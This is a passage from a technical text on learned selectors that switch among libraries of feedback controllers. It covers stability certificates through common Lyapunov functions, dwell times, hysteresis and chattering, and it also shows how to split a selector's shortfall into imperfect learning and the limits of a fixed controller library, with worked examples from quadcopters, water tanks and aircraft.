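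These methods require designers to know the plant's dynamics and to find a suitable L. Perkins and Barto acknowledge that designers who know the dynamics could also train the selector in simulation, where failures do no damage. They suggest looking for a single L that works for a family of plants, so that the selector could learn safely on whichever one it controls.

### One Lyapunov function for a whole library

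Energy worked for the pendulum, but many plants have no such obvious candidate. Engineers then usually try a quadratic function,

V(z) = zᵀPz

where z is the list of errors and P is a symmetric matrix that makes V positive unless every error is zero. If the errors change according to ż = Aᵢz when controller i is active, then

V̇ = zᵀ(AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ)z

The designers need one P that satisfies

AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ ≤ −Q for every controller i

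where Q is another matrix for which zᵀQz is positive unless z is zero. The inequality means that V falls at a rate of at least zᵀQz under every controller. V is then a common Lyapunov function. Because the state does not jump when the selector switches, neither does V, so no sequence of choices can make it rise.

For the drone on a line, replace the soft and stiff springs with two better-damped controllers, a gentle one that commands −e − 2v and a brisk one that commands −2e − 3v. Let V = 3e² + 2ev + v², which corresponds to a P with rows (3, 1) and (1, 1). Using ė = v, the rates of change are

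gentle: V̇ = −2e² − 2v²

brisk: V̇ = −2e² − 2v² − 2(e + v)²

V therefore falls at a rate of at least 2e² + 2v² whichever controller is active. Under the soft and stiff springs, the same V rises whenever the drone passes through the target, at a rate of 1.8 per second when its speed is 1. No other common Lyapunov function exists for those two controllers, because it would rule out the growing swings.

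Liberzon (2023) explains in *Commutation relations and stability of switched systems* that, conversely, a common Lyapunov function must exist if the plant settles at a guaranteed rate under every switching sequence. That function need not be quadratic. In 1999 Dayawansa and Martin constructed two linear systems, each with two state variables, that are stable under all switching although no single P works for both. A computer can search for P efficiently, but failing to find one does not show that switching is dangerous.

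Some libraries are safe for the simpler reason that their controllers commute, which means that the order in which they run doesn't change the result. In the water tank under average demand, three half-hours under the gentle controller and two under the brisk one leave 0.8³ × 0.5² = 12.8% of the original distance from the target, in any order. For linear plants, Liberzon describes how to construct a common P for any library of commuting controllers that are each stable, by solving one equation per controller. Few useful libraries commute, so most designers need the numerical search.

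Other researchers train a neural network to supply the Lyapunov function. According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, it is an open problem whether the certificate stays valid when the network only approximates one, or when the plant reaches states unlike those in the training data. A matrix P is easier to verify because a reviewer can check the inequality for each controller.

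### Certifying 81 flight controllers

In their earlier quadcopter study, Tsai and colleagues used a separate matrix for each setting of the controller. This proves that each setting is safe if the controller stays in it, but not that switching between settings is safe, because the function that has to decrease changes with every switch. A state with a low value under one matrix may have a high value under the next. Flights with random selection averaged 987 switches, compared with 27 for the trained selector. The aircraft stayed safe in all 40 of these random-selection flights, but the proof does not explain this experimental result.

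In the later study, with 81 controllers, Tsai and colleagues closed this gap by finding one P for the whole library. Their z contains 14 numbers. Twelve are the errors in position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) in three directions, and the other two describe the aircraft's heading. The control law uses a model of the aircraft to cancel its nonlinear behaviour, which leaves linear equations for the errors. The certificate therefore holds only if the model is accurate and the motors can produce the commanded output. The controllers differ in how quickly they remove errors. Each direction has three possible speeds, 0.8, 1 and 1.2 times a nominal value, and the heading has three settings of its own, giving 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations.

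The planned flight path also disturbs the errors as it curves and changes speed, so V does not fall everywhere. To find an invariant set, the designers choose a value ρ and take the set of all states with V ≤ ρ. This set must be large enough that V falls at its edge despite the disturbance, and small enough to stay within the permitted error limits.

The simple drone illustrates both requirements. Suppose gusts can accelerate it by up to 0.1 metres per second squared, and it must stay within 0.5 metres of the target. The gusts can add at most 2|e + v| × 0.1 to V̇. With the gentle and brisk controllers, V still falls whenever e² + v² is above 0.02, which is always true when V is above about 0.07. Since V equals 2e² + (e + v)², the position error stays within 0.5 metres as long as V is at most 0.5. Any ρ from 0.07 to 0.5 therefore defines a certified set. If gusts could reach 0.3, the lower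 limit would rise to about 0.61, above the upper limit, and this proof would fail.

For the quadcopter, Tsai and colleagues chose ρ ≈ 2.27. In the flights used to measure performance, V started at no more than 0.11% of ρ, deep inside the set, so those flights provide little evidence about its edge. The 700 flights described earlier provide better evidence, because some of them started at 90% of ρ.

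### How much the trained selector improved hovering

The main test was a flight of 1 metre forward, 0.5 metres sideways and 0.25 metres up, followed by a hover. The aircraft had to be close to its destination and moving slowly within 3.66 seconds. The selector chose a setting every 0.1 seconds. Tsai and colleagues trained it with penalties for errors, effort and switching, but not for leaving the safe set, because within the model no choice could cause that.

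In 40 test scenarios, the selector's average hover error was 10.9 millimetres, 17.9% lower than the 13.3 millimetres for a single fixed setting. The selector also settled at the destination 9 milliseconds sooner. Both were safe and on time in every flight.

Zahed, Tsai and colleagues (2026) trained such a selector in *Online Reinforcement Learning for Safe Gain Scheduling in Nonlinear Quadrotor Control*, a related study by the same group. In a representative flight, it chose aggressive settings early, when errors were large, and milder ones as the aircraft approached its hover.

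Tsai and colleagues also varied how long the selector had to keep each choice, using 40 new scenarios. With the usual 0.1 seconds, its hover error was 18.7% lower than with the fixed setting. With 0.2 seconds, it switched 46% less often and its error was still 16.6% lower. With 0.5 seconds, the advantage was substantially smaller. Since the certificate holds for any switching pattern, designers can choose the hold time purely on performance, for example to spare the motors.

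The fixed setting in these comparisons was the median one, with nominal speed in all three directions and the middle option for heading. Tsai and colleagues chose it before the tests, so they could not have picked a weak baseline after seeing the results. But it may not be the best of the 81 settings, so the 17.9% gain does not measure regret, which is relative to the best fixed setting. Another fixed setting might capture part of the gain without any learning.

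In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) reviewed comparisons between learned and classical quadcopter controllers. They found that researchers had often trained the learned controller on the task but tuned the classical one by hand, sometimes only for hovering. When they tuned the classical controller automatically, with the same objective and flight paths as the learned one, and gave both the same information about the path ahead, the gap was much smaller than earlier work had reported. On an ordinary quadcopter, the average position error was 0.119 metres for the learned controller and 0.158 metres for the classical one. On a quadcopter carrying a fixed arm, the classical controller scored slightly higher overall, 13.79 against 13.62 out of 15.

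The learned controllers in that study commanded the aircraft directly, so we can't tell from these figures how much of a selector's advantage would remain if the fixed controller were better tuned. To test this directly, one could fly all 81 fixed settings in 40 practice scenarios, which would take 3,240 ten-second flights, or only nine hours of simulated time. One could then compare the best setting with the selector in the test scenarios. Perkins and Barto made this kind of comparison for the noisy pendulum, and the selector beat the best single controller by a wide margin.

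### Wind, delay and a wider library

Tsai and colleagues also tested conditions that the certificate does not cover, and added a selector with a different library. The library's 81 settings used speeds of 0.6, 1 and 1.6 times nominal. Each setting is stable alone, but the search for a common P failed. In these tests, they counted the aircraft as safe if it stayed at least 0.15 metres above the ground, moved no more than 6 metres sideways and tilted no more than about 60 degrees, which is a looser standard than staying inside the certified set.

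| Condition | Fixed median setting | Selector with certified library | Selector with wider library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind of 2 m/s | 100% safe, 100% on time, hover error 12.5 cm | 100% safe, 82% on time, 9.9 cm | 100% safe, 100% on time, 12.5 cm |
| Aircraft differs from the model | 100% safe, 20% on time, 3.9 cm | 100% safe, 22.5% on time, 5.0 cm | 100% safe, 6.5% on time, 3.6 cm |
| Sensor readings 60 ms late | 100% safe, 100% on time, 1.4 cm | 100% safe, 100% on time, 1.3 cm | 2% safe, 81.5% on time, 33 cm |
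| All of these with sensor noise, but wind of 1.5 m/s | 100% safe, 10% on time, 8.9 cm | 100% safe, 12.5% on time, 8.3 cm | 0% safe, 0% on time |

In the 2-metre-per-second wind, the certified library's selector hovered about 21% more accurately than the fixed setting but missed the deadline in 18% of flights. The fixed setting never missed it, so it would suit an operator who cares most about arriving on time better. The hover errors include only flights in which the aircraft reached its destination and stayed there, which could make a policy that sometimes failed to do so look more accurate than it was. At 2.5 metres per second every policy met the deadline less often, and at 3 metres per second none met it. All flights in wind were safe.

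With readings 60 milliseconds late, the selector was safe in every flight with the certified library and in only 2% of flights with the wider one. This is weaker evidence for the certificate than it looks, because the wider library also contained faster settings. Faster controllers tolerate less delay because they react more strongly to outdated information.

The size of this effect can be estimated. The gain ranges that Zahed and colleagues list match a nominal vertical controller whose errors decay at rates of 2, 3, 4 and 5 per second. The longest delay that a single control loop tolerates is its phase margin divided by its crossover frequency. The crossover frequency marks the fastest oscillation that the loop still corrects strongly, and the phase margin is how far its correction can lag before it feeds the oscillation instead. For the nominal vertical controller these are about 1.21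 radians and 14.1 radians per second, so the limit is 86 milliseconds. The limit shrinks in proportion as the controller gets faster:

| Vertical speed, relative to nominal | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest tolerable delay | 107 ms | 86 ms | 71 ms | 54 ms |

Every vertical setting in the certified library can tolerate a delay of 60 milliseconds, but the fastest in the wider library cannot, even if the selector never switches. The wider range of speeds could therefore explain the failures by itself. The selector with the wider library was on time in 81.5% of flights but safe in only 2%, so in most flights it lost control after reaching the destination. This timing is also what one would expect from a slowly growing oscillation.

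No policy was safe with a delay of 100 milliseconds, which exceeds the estimated limit of 86 milliseconds for the fixed median setting. The estimate assumes that both studies used the same nominal speeds. That assumption is consistent with the slowest decay rate that Tsai and colleagues report for the wider library. The estimate also leaves out the 20 milliseconds between controller updates, and including them would lower all the limits somewhat.

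The fixed setting's safety at 60 milliseconds supports the same conclusion, since a controller that never switches gains nothing from a common certificate. To isolate the certificate's effect, Tsai and colleagues would need to compare libraries with the same range of speeds, only one of which has a common P. They could also fly the wider library's fastest setting without switching under the 60-millisecond delay. If it failed, the missing certificate could not be the cause.

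Requiring a common P limited how far apart the settings could be, but this did not visibly worsen performance in normal conditions, where the selector with the wider library had a hover error about 14% higher than the one with the certified library. When the aircraft differed from the model, the wider library gave the lowest hover error of the three but was on time least often. Designers must therefore judge whether their plant will need the extreme settings that a common certificate excludes.

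## Limiting how often the selector may switch

Some plants need controllers that share no common Lyapunov function. Designers can still put these controllers in one library if they limit how often the selector switches.

### Two stable controllers that are unstable together

Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The state x is a pair of numbers, and it helps to picture them as a position and a velocity. The plant follows

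xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ

where A has rows (1.05, 0.5) and (0, 1.05), and B is the column (0, 1), so the command changes only the velocity. Each controller sets u = −Kx. Two of the four in the library have K₁ = (3.20, 2.58) and K₂ = (0.69, 0.83). Without disturbances, each step multiplies the state by the matrix A − BK:

controller 1: rows (1.05, 0.5) and (−3.20, −1.53)

controller 2: rows (1.05, 0.5) and (−0.69, 0.22)

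The state eventually shrinks to zero if the matrix's spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. The radius is about 0.49 for controller 1 and 0.76 for controller 2, so each is stable alone. If the selector alternates between them at every step, the matrix for two steps is the product of their matrices, which has a radius of about 1.18. The state then grows by about 18% every two steps.

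The table follows the size of the state, √(position² + velocity²), from a position of 1 and a velocity of 0.

| Controller in charge | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 3.37 | 1.61 | 0.80 | 0.39 | below 0.01 |
| 2 only | 1.26 | 1.16 | 0.80 | 0.40 | below 0.01 |
| 1 and 2 in turn | 3.37 | 1.51 | 3.97 | 1.78 | 6.81 |

Controller 1 pushes hard, and after one step the velocity is −3.2. Whichever controller acts next, the position overshoots the target to about −0.5. Controller 1 would reverse the velocity to 1.5, bringing the plant back toward the target. Controller 2 brakes more gently and leaves the velocity at −1.4, so the plant is still moving away from the target when controller 1 returns and pushes hard again. By step 100 the state is about 5,500 times its original size.

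### How long each controller must stay in charge

A dwell time prevents this growth. To calculate one, designers need a guarantee for each controller acting alone:

‖xₜ‖ ≤ κρᵗ‖x₀‖ + βW

Here ‖x‖ is the size of the state, W is the largest possible disturbance, and β measures how strongly disturbances build up. The effect of the starting state fades at rate ρ < 1, and the factor κ ≥ 1 allows for temporary growth like the jump to 3.37 in the table.

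Suppose the selector keeps every controller for at least τ steps. Leaving disturbances aside, the state at each switch is then at most κρ^τ times as large as at the switch before. It cannot keep growing if κρ^τ is below 1, and taking logarithms gives

τ > log κ / log(1/ρ)

Nakamura and colleagues use κ = 5.2 and ρ = 0.78 for all four controllers. The formula gives 1.649/0.248 ≈ 6.6, so the dwell time must be at least 7 steps. κ is this large because one of the other two controllers can multiply the size of the state by about 4 in its first step.

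Disturbances add up to βW between one switch and the next, and the earlier additions shrink by the factor κρ^τ each time. Summing this series gives a limit on the state at every step:

‖xₜ‖ ≤ κ‖x₀‖ + (κ/(1 − κρ^τ) + 1)βW

The factor in front of βW shows how much a longer dwell time helps.

| Dwell time τ | κρ^τ | Factor multiplying βW | Longest wait for a wanted switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps | 0.91 | 61 | 6 steps |
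| 8 steps | 0.71 | 19 | 7 steps |
| 10 steps | 0.43 | 10 | 9 steps |
| 14 steps | 0.16 | 7 | 13 steps |

Raising the dwell time from 7 to 14 steps cuts the factor from about 61 to about 7, and most of that reduction comes from the first few added steps. Raising it further gains little, because the factor can never fall below 6.2. With a dwell time of 14, however, the selector may have to wait 13 steps to respond to a change in conditions.

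These limits are conservative. If the selector alternates between controllers 1 and 2 and holds each for only two steps, the state still shrinks to about 59% of its size every four steps. The formula gives a minimum of seven steps because it uses a single κ and ρ to cover every pattern of switching among all four controllers. Designers who find seven steps too slow could look for tighter values of κ and ρ or check the possible switching patterns directly, but simulating a few patterns would not replace the proof.

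The calculation also requires a model of the plant. Chekan, Etesami and Langbort (2026), in *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching*, instead estimate the dwell times from data as the plant runs. Their plant has several modes, each with its own unknown dynamics. An outside authority announces which mode comes next, and the algorithm decides when to switch to it and designs the controller for each mode. One of their examples is a doctor who chooses a patient's next treatment but must give the current one time to work. They warn that rapid switching can seem to give the lowest control cost even while it makes the plant's state grow without limit.

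According to *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026), switching and slow decisions affect stability jointly, so designers cannot set a limit for each separately. If a selector takes several steps to compute its choice, a dwell time that assumes instant decisions may be too short.

### Choosing controllers by their past costs

Nakamura and colleagues add a dwell time to a selector that learns while the plant runs. After each step, the selector observes the new state and learns the cost function for that step, which might depend on the price of electricity. It uses the plant model to infer the disturbance's effect, then replays the same disturbance for each controller in a simulated run where that controller has been in charge from the start. The selector can then evaluate the cost function for every controller, including those it didn't use.

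The selector then gives each controller a probability based on its total simulated cost so far, a rule known as Hedge or exponential weights:

pᵢ is proportional to exp(−η × total cost of controller i)

The number η sets how strongly the selector favours controllers with low costs. If η = 0.5 and two controllers have total costs of 10 and 12, their probabilities are 73% and 27%. If the next step adds 1 to the first total and 0.7 to the second, the probabilities become 70% and 30%.

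If the selector drew a new controller from these probabilities at every step, it would switch far too often (41% of the time in the example). The algorithm therefore uses lazy sampling, in which the selector keeps the current controller if its probability has not fallen. If that probability has fallen from 73% to 70%, the selector keeps the controller with probability 70/73 and otherwise picks one whose probability has risen. Each controller is still chosen with its correct probability at every step, but the chance of a switch drops from 41% to 3%, the lowest possible.

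Even then, two switches could occur in a row by chance. The last stage, the dwell-time filter, treats the lazy sample as a request. It keeps the active controller until τ steps have passed since the last switch, then accepts a request for a different one. The limit on the state holds for any sequence of requests, so designers could put the same filter after a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and the limit would still hold after retraining.

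Nakamura and colleagues prove that the expected regret after T steps with N controllers grows no faster than √(T log N). If the plant runs four times as long, this bound doubles, so the bound on average regret per step halves. Increasing the library from 4 controllers to 81 multiplies the bound by only about 1.8. The filter does not change this growth rate, because the active controller differs from the requested one for fewer than τ steps after a request changes.

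This rate is possible because the selector simulates all the controllers. A selector that sees only the cost it incurs has to try controllers to learn about them. *Online switching control with stability and regret guarantees* (2023) proves a bound for that case that grows as T^(2/3), even when the pool may contain destabilising controllers. Over a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, though the bounds also include constants that depend on the plant. *Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* (2026) also replays the candidate controllers, but uses the results to build a path for the plant to follow. This method may issue commands that none of the controllers would give, so a reviewer could no longer examine every control rule in advance.

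The proof requires sensors that measure the whole state and a model accurate enough to replay the disturbances. The disturbances must stay within a known limit, and small changes in the state or command must not change the cost too abruptly. Every controller must be stable with known κ and ρ, and two runs under the same controller with the same disturbances must converge even if they start from different states. The disturbances and cost functions must also not depend on which controller the selector picks. For the water tank, this condition would fail if switching controllers changed the water pressure and residents used more or less water as a result.

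### When the filter made a difference

Nakamura and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulation on the plant described above. In the first test, the costs of position and velocity errors had a 25% chance of changing at each step. Over 500 trials, the algorithm had much lower average regret than an earlier method that receives only the costs it incurs. Removing the lazy sampling or the filter made little difference.

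The second test used a sequence of costs designed to keep reversing which of controllers 1 and 2 had the lower total, so that the selector would switch often unless the filter prevented it. Without the filter, both the state and the regret became much larger over 300 trials, but with a dwell time of 7 steps, both stayed small.

The second test shows that the instability can occur with a working selector, so the first test alone could have wrongly suggested that the filter was unnecessary. The costs in the second test were chosen to provoke the instability, so it does not measure how often the problem would happen in practice. The quadcopter flights with random switching stayed safe without a common certificate, but they are weak evidence that one is unnecessary, because random switching may never produce the pattern that causes a particular library to fail.

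### Chattering

A selector can also switch too often because its sensors are imprecise. *A Timer-Based Hybrid Supervisor for Robust, Chatter-Free Policy Switching* (de Priester and Sanfelice, 2025) illustrates this with a point that moves along a line and must settle at −1 or 1. One controller steers it to −1 and the other to 1, at a speed equal to the measured distance from the target, up to 1 per second. Every 0.05 seconds, the selector picks the controller with the higher estimated future reward, which near the middle is the one with the closer target.

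Suppose the point is at −0.1 and the sensor reads 0.3 too high. The selector receives 0.2 and steers toward 1, which moves the point to −0.06. The next reading is 0.3 too low, so the selector receives −0.36 and steers toward −1, which moves the point back to about −0.09. If the errors continue to alternate, the point stays near the middle and never reaches either target. This rapid switching is called chattering.

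Chattering here keeps the plant from finishing its task but, unlike the alternation in the first example, does not make the state grow. In a real machine, it could wear out valves or motors. It can also cause collisions. In *Hysteresis-Based RL* (de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw, 2022), a simulated vehicle learned to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, depending on which side of the centre line it was on. With measurement noise of 0.1, a vehicle that started on the centre line kept switching between left and right and drove into the obstacle. Rapid switching averages the two commands over time, so it has the same effect as blending them, which can also make a vehicle hit a post.

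A common Lyapunov function would not have prevented either failure, because the controllers drive the system toward different states. Even where one exists, it rules out instability but not chattering.

### A timer that looks ahead

De Priester and Sanfelice's supervisor sets a new dwell time at each switch. It picks the controller with the highest estimated reward, then uses a noise-free model to predict where that controller will take the plant. The dwell time ends when another controller is first predicted to be better by a set margin μ, a fraction of the current controller's estimated reward. The dwell time is capped at a maximum, which was 0.5 seconds in their tests. Once the timer runs out, the supervisor switches only if another controller now has the highest estimate.

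In the example on the line, the controller heading for 1 looks steadily better as the point approaches its target. The supervisor therefore keeps that controller for the full 0.5 seconds, by which time the point has moved about 0.39 from the middle. This is more than the measurement error of 0.3, so a bad reading can no longer make the other target look closer.

de Priester and Sanfelice give a rule for choosing the maximum time: it should exceed the size of the noise divided by the plant's top speed, which here is 0.3 seconds. This is a bare minimum, because the plant does not always move at top speed. The point slows as it approaches its target and takes about 0.36 seconds to travel 0.3. The margin μ should be larger than any change that noise alone could cause in the estimated rewards, again as a fraction of their typical size. If the maximum time and μ are both too large, the supervisor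 may keep a poor controller for too long.

They also compared three supervisors on a plane with four targets, measurement noise of 0.1 and a reward that made the best choice of target less obvious. The supervisor that always picked the highest estimate chattered and sometimes never reached a target. It chattered from one starting point even without noise. The supervisor with a fixed dwell time of 0.5 seconds worked from most starting points but could become trapped between two regions, switching each time the timer ran out. The predictive supervisor reached a target from every starting point they tried.

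The fixed timer's failure shows that a dwell time can limit the rate of switching without ensuring that the plant makes progress toward a target. The evidence for the predictive version is encouraging but narrow, since it comes from very simple simulated plants, a few starting points and one repeating pattern of noise. De Priester and Sanfelice also prove that their supervisor can still bring the plant to a target under some noise. However, they do not specify how much noise, and they assume that each controller's estimated reward falls steadily with distance from its target. The uneven reward in the four-target test may not satisfy that assumption.

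### Hysteresis and switching penalties

Hysteresis limits switching by position instead of time. The designers give neighbouring controllers overlapping regions, and the current controller stays active until the plant leaves its region. A household thermostat does this by turning the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. de Priester and colleagues divided the vehicle's surroundings into two overlapping regions and trained one policy for each. With the same noise of 0.1, the vehicle then passed the obstacle from all five starting points they tested.

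They require the overlap to be wider than the size of the noise. A cautious designer would make it at least twice as wide, because a reading that can be wrong by 0.1 in either direction can vary by 0.2 while the vehicle stays still. Designers also need to know where chattering is likely, which is harder for a plant with many state variables. The predictive timer is intended for such plants.

Hysteresis can respond to a large disturbance faster than a dwell time can, because it triggers a switch as soon as the plant is pushed out of its region, whereas a timer may still have several steps to run. *Robust output stabilization* (2009) compares the two and notes that the plant's output can drift into a range meant for another controller during a dwell time. Each controller must therefore cope temporarily with conditions outside its own range. Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptive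 Control*, point out that designers can combine the two methods. Designers would still need to check that the combination doesn't allow switches sooner than the stability calculation permits.

A third option is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each switch while training the selector. This is easy to add, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on how often the selector switches. If the penalty is 1 and switching would raise the expected reward by 2 before the penalty, the selector will switch, even if it also switched one step earlier.

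The right penalty is also hard to guess. In *TARC*, Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2025) trained robots to choose both a command and how long to hold it, with a penalty for each new command. This limits changes of command instead of changes of controller, but choosing the penalty is similarly difficult. For a simulated model car, the size of the penalty had almost no effect on how often the policy issued commands. For a simulated four-legged robot, a penalty of 0.001 or less had no effect. Raising it to 0.005 sharply reduced the number of commands without hurting performance, but at 0.05 performance collapsed.

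A variant that adjusted the penalty during training to meet a chosen budget worked better, bringing the robot's average rate of new commands within 5% of the target. But a budget on the average still allows a burst of changes in successive steps. Sukhija and colleagues also note that a robot holding a command cannot respond to a disturbance until the hold ends, so any method that reduces switching can delay a necessary reaction.

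Penalties make most sense when the harm builds up gradually, as with wear. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) used a simulator built from a factory's data to train a policy to run three air compressors there. The manufacturer limits how many times an hour the fixed-speed compressor may start and stop. The policy has an allowance that refills over time, and it loses reward when it exceeds that allowance. On a representative day of recorded demand, it used about 4% less energy than the factory's existing controller. If the limit must never be broken, a counter that blocks extra starts would be safer than a penalty, provided the designers can show that the air pressure stays within limits while the compressor waits.

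### Recognising these failures in logs

Each method fails in one way if the limit on switching is too loose and in another if it is too strict.

| Method | What it guarantees | What the log shows if the limit is too loose | What the log shows if it is too strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | A minimum time between switches, and a bounded state if that time is long enough | The state peaks after each switch, and the peaks get higher | The selector requests another controller for most of the hold while errors grow |
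| Hysteresis | No switch back until the measured state has crossed the overlap | The choice flips at almost every reading while the plant stays near one boundary | Errors persist inside the overlap, and switches come only at its far edge |
| Switching penalty | Nothing in any single run | Bursts of switches in successive steps, even if the hourly average looks acceptable | Hardly any switches, and costs rise when conditions change |

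The failure seen with the fixed timer leaves a different pattern in the log. The same few controllers take turns at intervals almost exactly equal to the dwell time, while the plant moves back and forth through the same states.

To tell these cases apart, engineers need to record both the controller the selector requested and the one that was active, along with the raw sensor readings and the estimated cost or reward of each option. If the log contains only the active controller, engineers can't tell whether the selector requested that controller or a timer was blocking a switch. They should also check the shortest interval between switches, since an average can hide a dangerous burst of switching.

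When the peaks in a log grow, engineers can restart a simulation from one of the logged states and run each controller alone with the recorded disturbances. If the plant settles under each controller, the switching is the likely cause, and a longer dwell time should help. If the plant doesn't settle under one of them, the problem is that controller or the conditions it faced, and keeping it active for longer would make matters worse.

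## Training the selector and measuring what the fixed set costs

A selector can only issue commands that its base controllers would issue. With N controllers, it therefore has at most N commands available in any state, provided each controller always gives the same command in that state. At 3.5 metres, the water tank's selector can lower the level by 0.2 or 0.5 metres in the next half-hour. At 2.5 metres, both controllers leave the level unchanged, so choosing between them makes no difference.

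Over several steps, the selector can switch between controllers to imitate responses that fall between theirs, if the dwell time allows. For example, half an hour of the gentle controller followed by half an hour of the brisk one takes the level from 3.5 metres to 2.9, as a single controller with K = 0.37 would. But no sequence of the two raises the level from 3.5 metres under average demand, because neither controller ever does.

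Training changes only which controller the selector picks. In Q-learning, a common method, the selector stores an estimate Q(x, i) of the total future cost if controller i acts next and the selector chooses as well as possible afterwards. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(x, i) ← Q(x, i) + α[c + minⱼ Q(x′, j) − Q(x, i)]

Here c is the cost of the step, x′ is the new state and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the estimate for the brisk controller at 3.5 metres is 3.00. Using that controller costs 2.00 in the first half-hour and leaves the level at 3 metres, where the lower of the two estimates is 0.67. With α = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 3.00 to 2.00 + 0.67 = 2.67, which gives 2.97. Except when exploring, the selector picks the controller with the lowest estimate.

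### An emergency that no controller in the library can handle

Suppose a pipe bursts and drains an extra 0.8 metres from the tank every half-hour. Under average demand, running the pump at full power would exactly replace the loss, but the brisk controller uses full power only once the level is 1.6 metres below its target. Starting from 2.5 metres, the level drops to 1.7, 1.3, 1.1, 1.0 and then 0.95, falling below the limit after two and a half hours. The gentle controller pumps less, so the level falls below the limit sooner, and switching between the two does no better than using the brisk one alone.

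More training cannot help here. The engineers need a third controller that runs the pump at full power, and they have to decide at which levels the selector may use it. If they allow it only below 3 metres, it can't push the level past 4 metres even when the pipe is intact and demand is low.

A real case of this kind occurred in July 1989, when a United Airlines DC-10 lost its flight controls after an engine failure and crashed at Sioux City, Iowa. A selector choosing among autopilots that move the control surfaces would have had no suitable option, because the surfaces had stopped responding. Warwick, in *Flight International*, lists the crash as the most notable of several hydraulic failures that led NASA to develop a control program that uses only engine thrust. According to Kolano, the research began within months of the crash. The program adds thrust to climb, reduces it to descend,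 and gives the left engine more thrust to turn right. On 29 August 1995, NASA used it to land an MD-11, the first time a transport aircraft had landed under engine power alone. The program ran on the aircraft's existing flight computers, so the missing part had been the control rule.

### Two parts of the shortfall

The burst pipe is an extreme case, but a fixed library usually costs something in ordinary operation too. Let J be the expected total cost of a policy. The trained selector's shortfall from the best possible policy splits into two parts:

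J(selector) − J(best possible) = [J(selector) − J(best switching)] + [J(best switching) − J(best possible)]

No selector using this library can outperform the best switching policy. The first bracket is the shortfall from what the selector failed to learn, and the second is the shortfall from what the library excludes. *Co-Design Gym* (2026) similarly separates two shortfalls for robots whose bodies and control policies engineers design together. Better training can remove the shortfall due to an imperfect policy, but not the one due to a fixed body.

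Suppose the tank is at 3.5 metres under average demand, with the same costs as before, except that electricity is three times as expensive in the first half-hour. Pump work in that half-hour then costs 12u² instead of 4u². Suppose also that the trained selector uses the gentle controller for an hour and then the brisk one.

| Policy | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Brisk controller throughout | 4.667 |
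| Gentle controller throughout (best fixed member) | 3.542 |
| Trained selector: gentle for an hour, then brisk | 3.315 |
| Best switching policy: gentle for half an hour, then brisk | 3.187 |
| Best possible policy: any pump setting at each step | 3.111 |

The selector's shortfall is 0.204, of which 0.128 comes from imperfect learning and 0.076 from the fixed library of controllers. The designers should therefore improve the training before they add controllers. A perfect third controller could remove at most 0.076 of the shortfall, or about 2.4% of the best switching policy's cost.

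The selector's regret is about −0.23, which on its own would suggest that nothing was left to gain.

### Estimating the two parts on a real plant

Designers should first simulate each controller alone to find the best one, because switching between controllers may add very little. In *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning* (2026), a system that chose at each step between a learned policy's plan and a model-predictive controller's plan scored 0.196, compared with 0.194 for the learned policy alone.

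The best switching policy is harder to find. A computer can try all 1,024 sequences of ten decisions between two controllers, but with 81 controllers there are about 10¹⁹ sequences. A search over recorded disturbances also chooses each controller using data on later disturbances, so its result is better than a real selector could achieve.

Hussing, Kearns and colleagues (2024) study a simpler rule in *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles*. At every step, the rule picks the controller that would do best if it were used from then on. They prove that this is never worse than always using the best single controller, provided the value estimates are accurate. For the tank with expensive electricity, the rule finds the best schedule. In one small example from the paper, a policy that always goes left and one that always goes right can each collect a reward of at most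 2, while the rule collects a reward at every step.

The rule can also do far worse than a good combination of the policies. In another example, three policies always go right, left or up. From a certain state, going right earns a tiny reward and then nothing, while the other two policies earn nothing on their own. The rule therefore goes right, although using several of the policies in turn would earn a full reward at almost every later step. Tiny errors in the estimates can also reduce a nearly perfect score to zero. In simulated robot-arm tasks, Hussing and colleagues' learned version of the rule always did at least as well as the better of its two policies, and it sometimes completed a task that neither could. The rule is a useful benchmark for a trained selector, but it doesn't show how well the best selector would do.

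Designers can estimate the best possible policy by training an unrestricted learner in simulation, but that learner will be imperfect too. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) compares controllers for a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. The best learned policy had a typical tracking error of 0.142 metres, and a hand-designed controller based on the exact model had 0.146. This could mean the hand-designed controller was nearly optimal, or that the learner missed a better policy.

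*Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by constructing test plants whose optimal policies are known. As the actuators got stronger, the optimal policy improved faster than the learned ones, so the gap between them widened. Comparing the selector with an unrestricted learner is therefore likely to underestimate how much performance the library excludes, especially on plants with powerful actuators. If the learner does worse than the selector, the comparison gives no information about the library.

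When an unrestricted learner finds something better, engineers may be able to add it to the library. In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simple fixed controller for a simulated industrial plant scored −291.56. When retuned with settings that a learner had discovered, it matched the best learned agent's score of −204.92. The retuned controller was still a simple rule that a reviewer could check.

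### Choosing algorithms or choosing actions

A library limits the final result, but it can give the learner a better start. Tavares, Anbalagan and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithms or Actions?*, asked when that start is worth the limit. They compared a learner that chooses directly among a set A of actions with one that chooses among a set X of algorithms, each of which then picks an action. Their theorem says:

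If some algorithm picks the best action with probability greater than |X|/|A|, then for some finite number of training iterations, choosing among algorithms is more likely to produce the best action than choosing among actions directly. In the long run, choosing among actions is at least as good.

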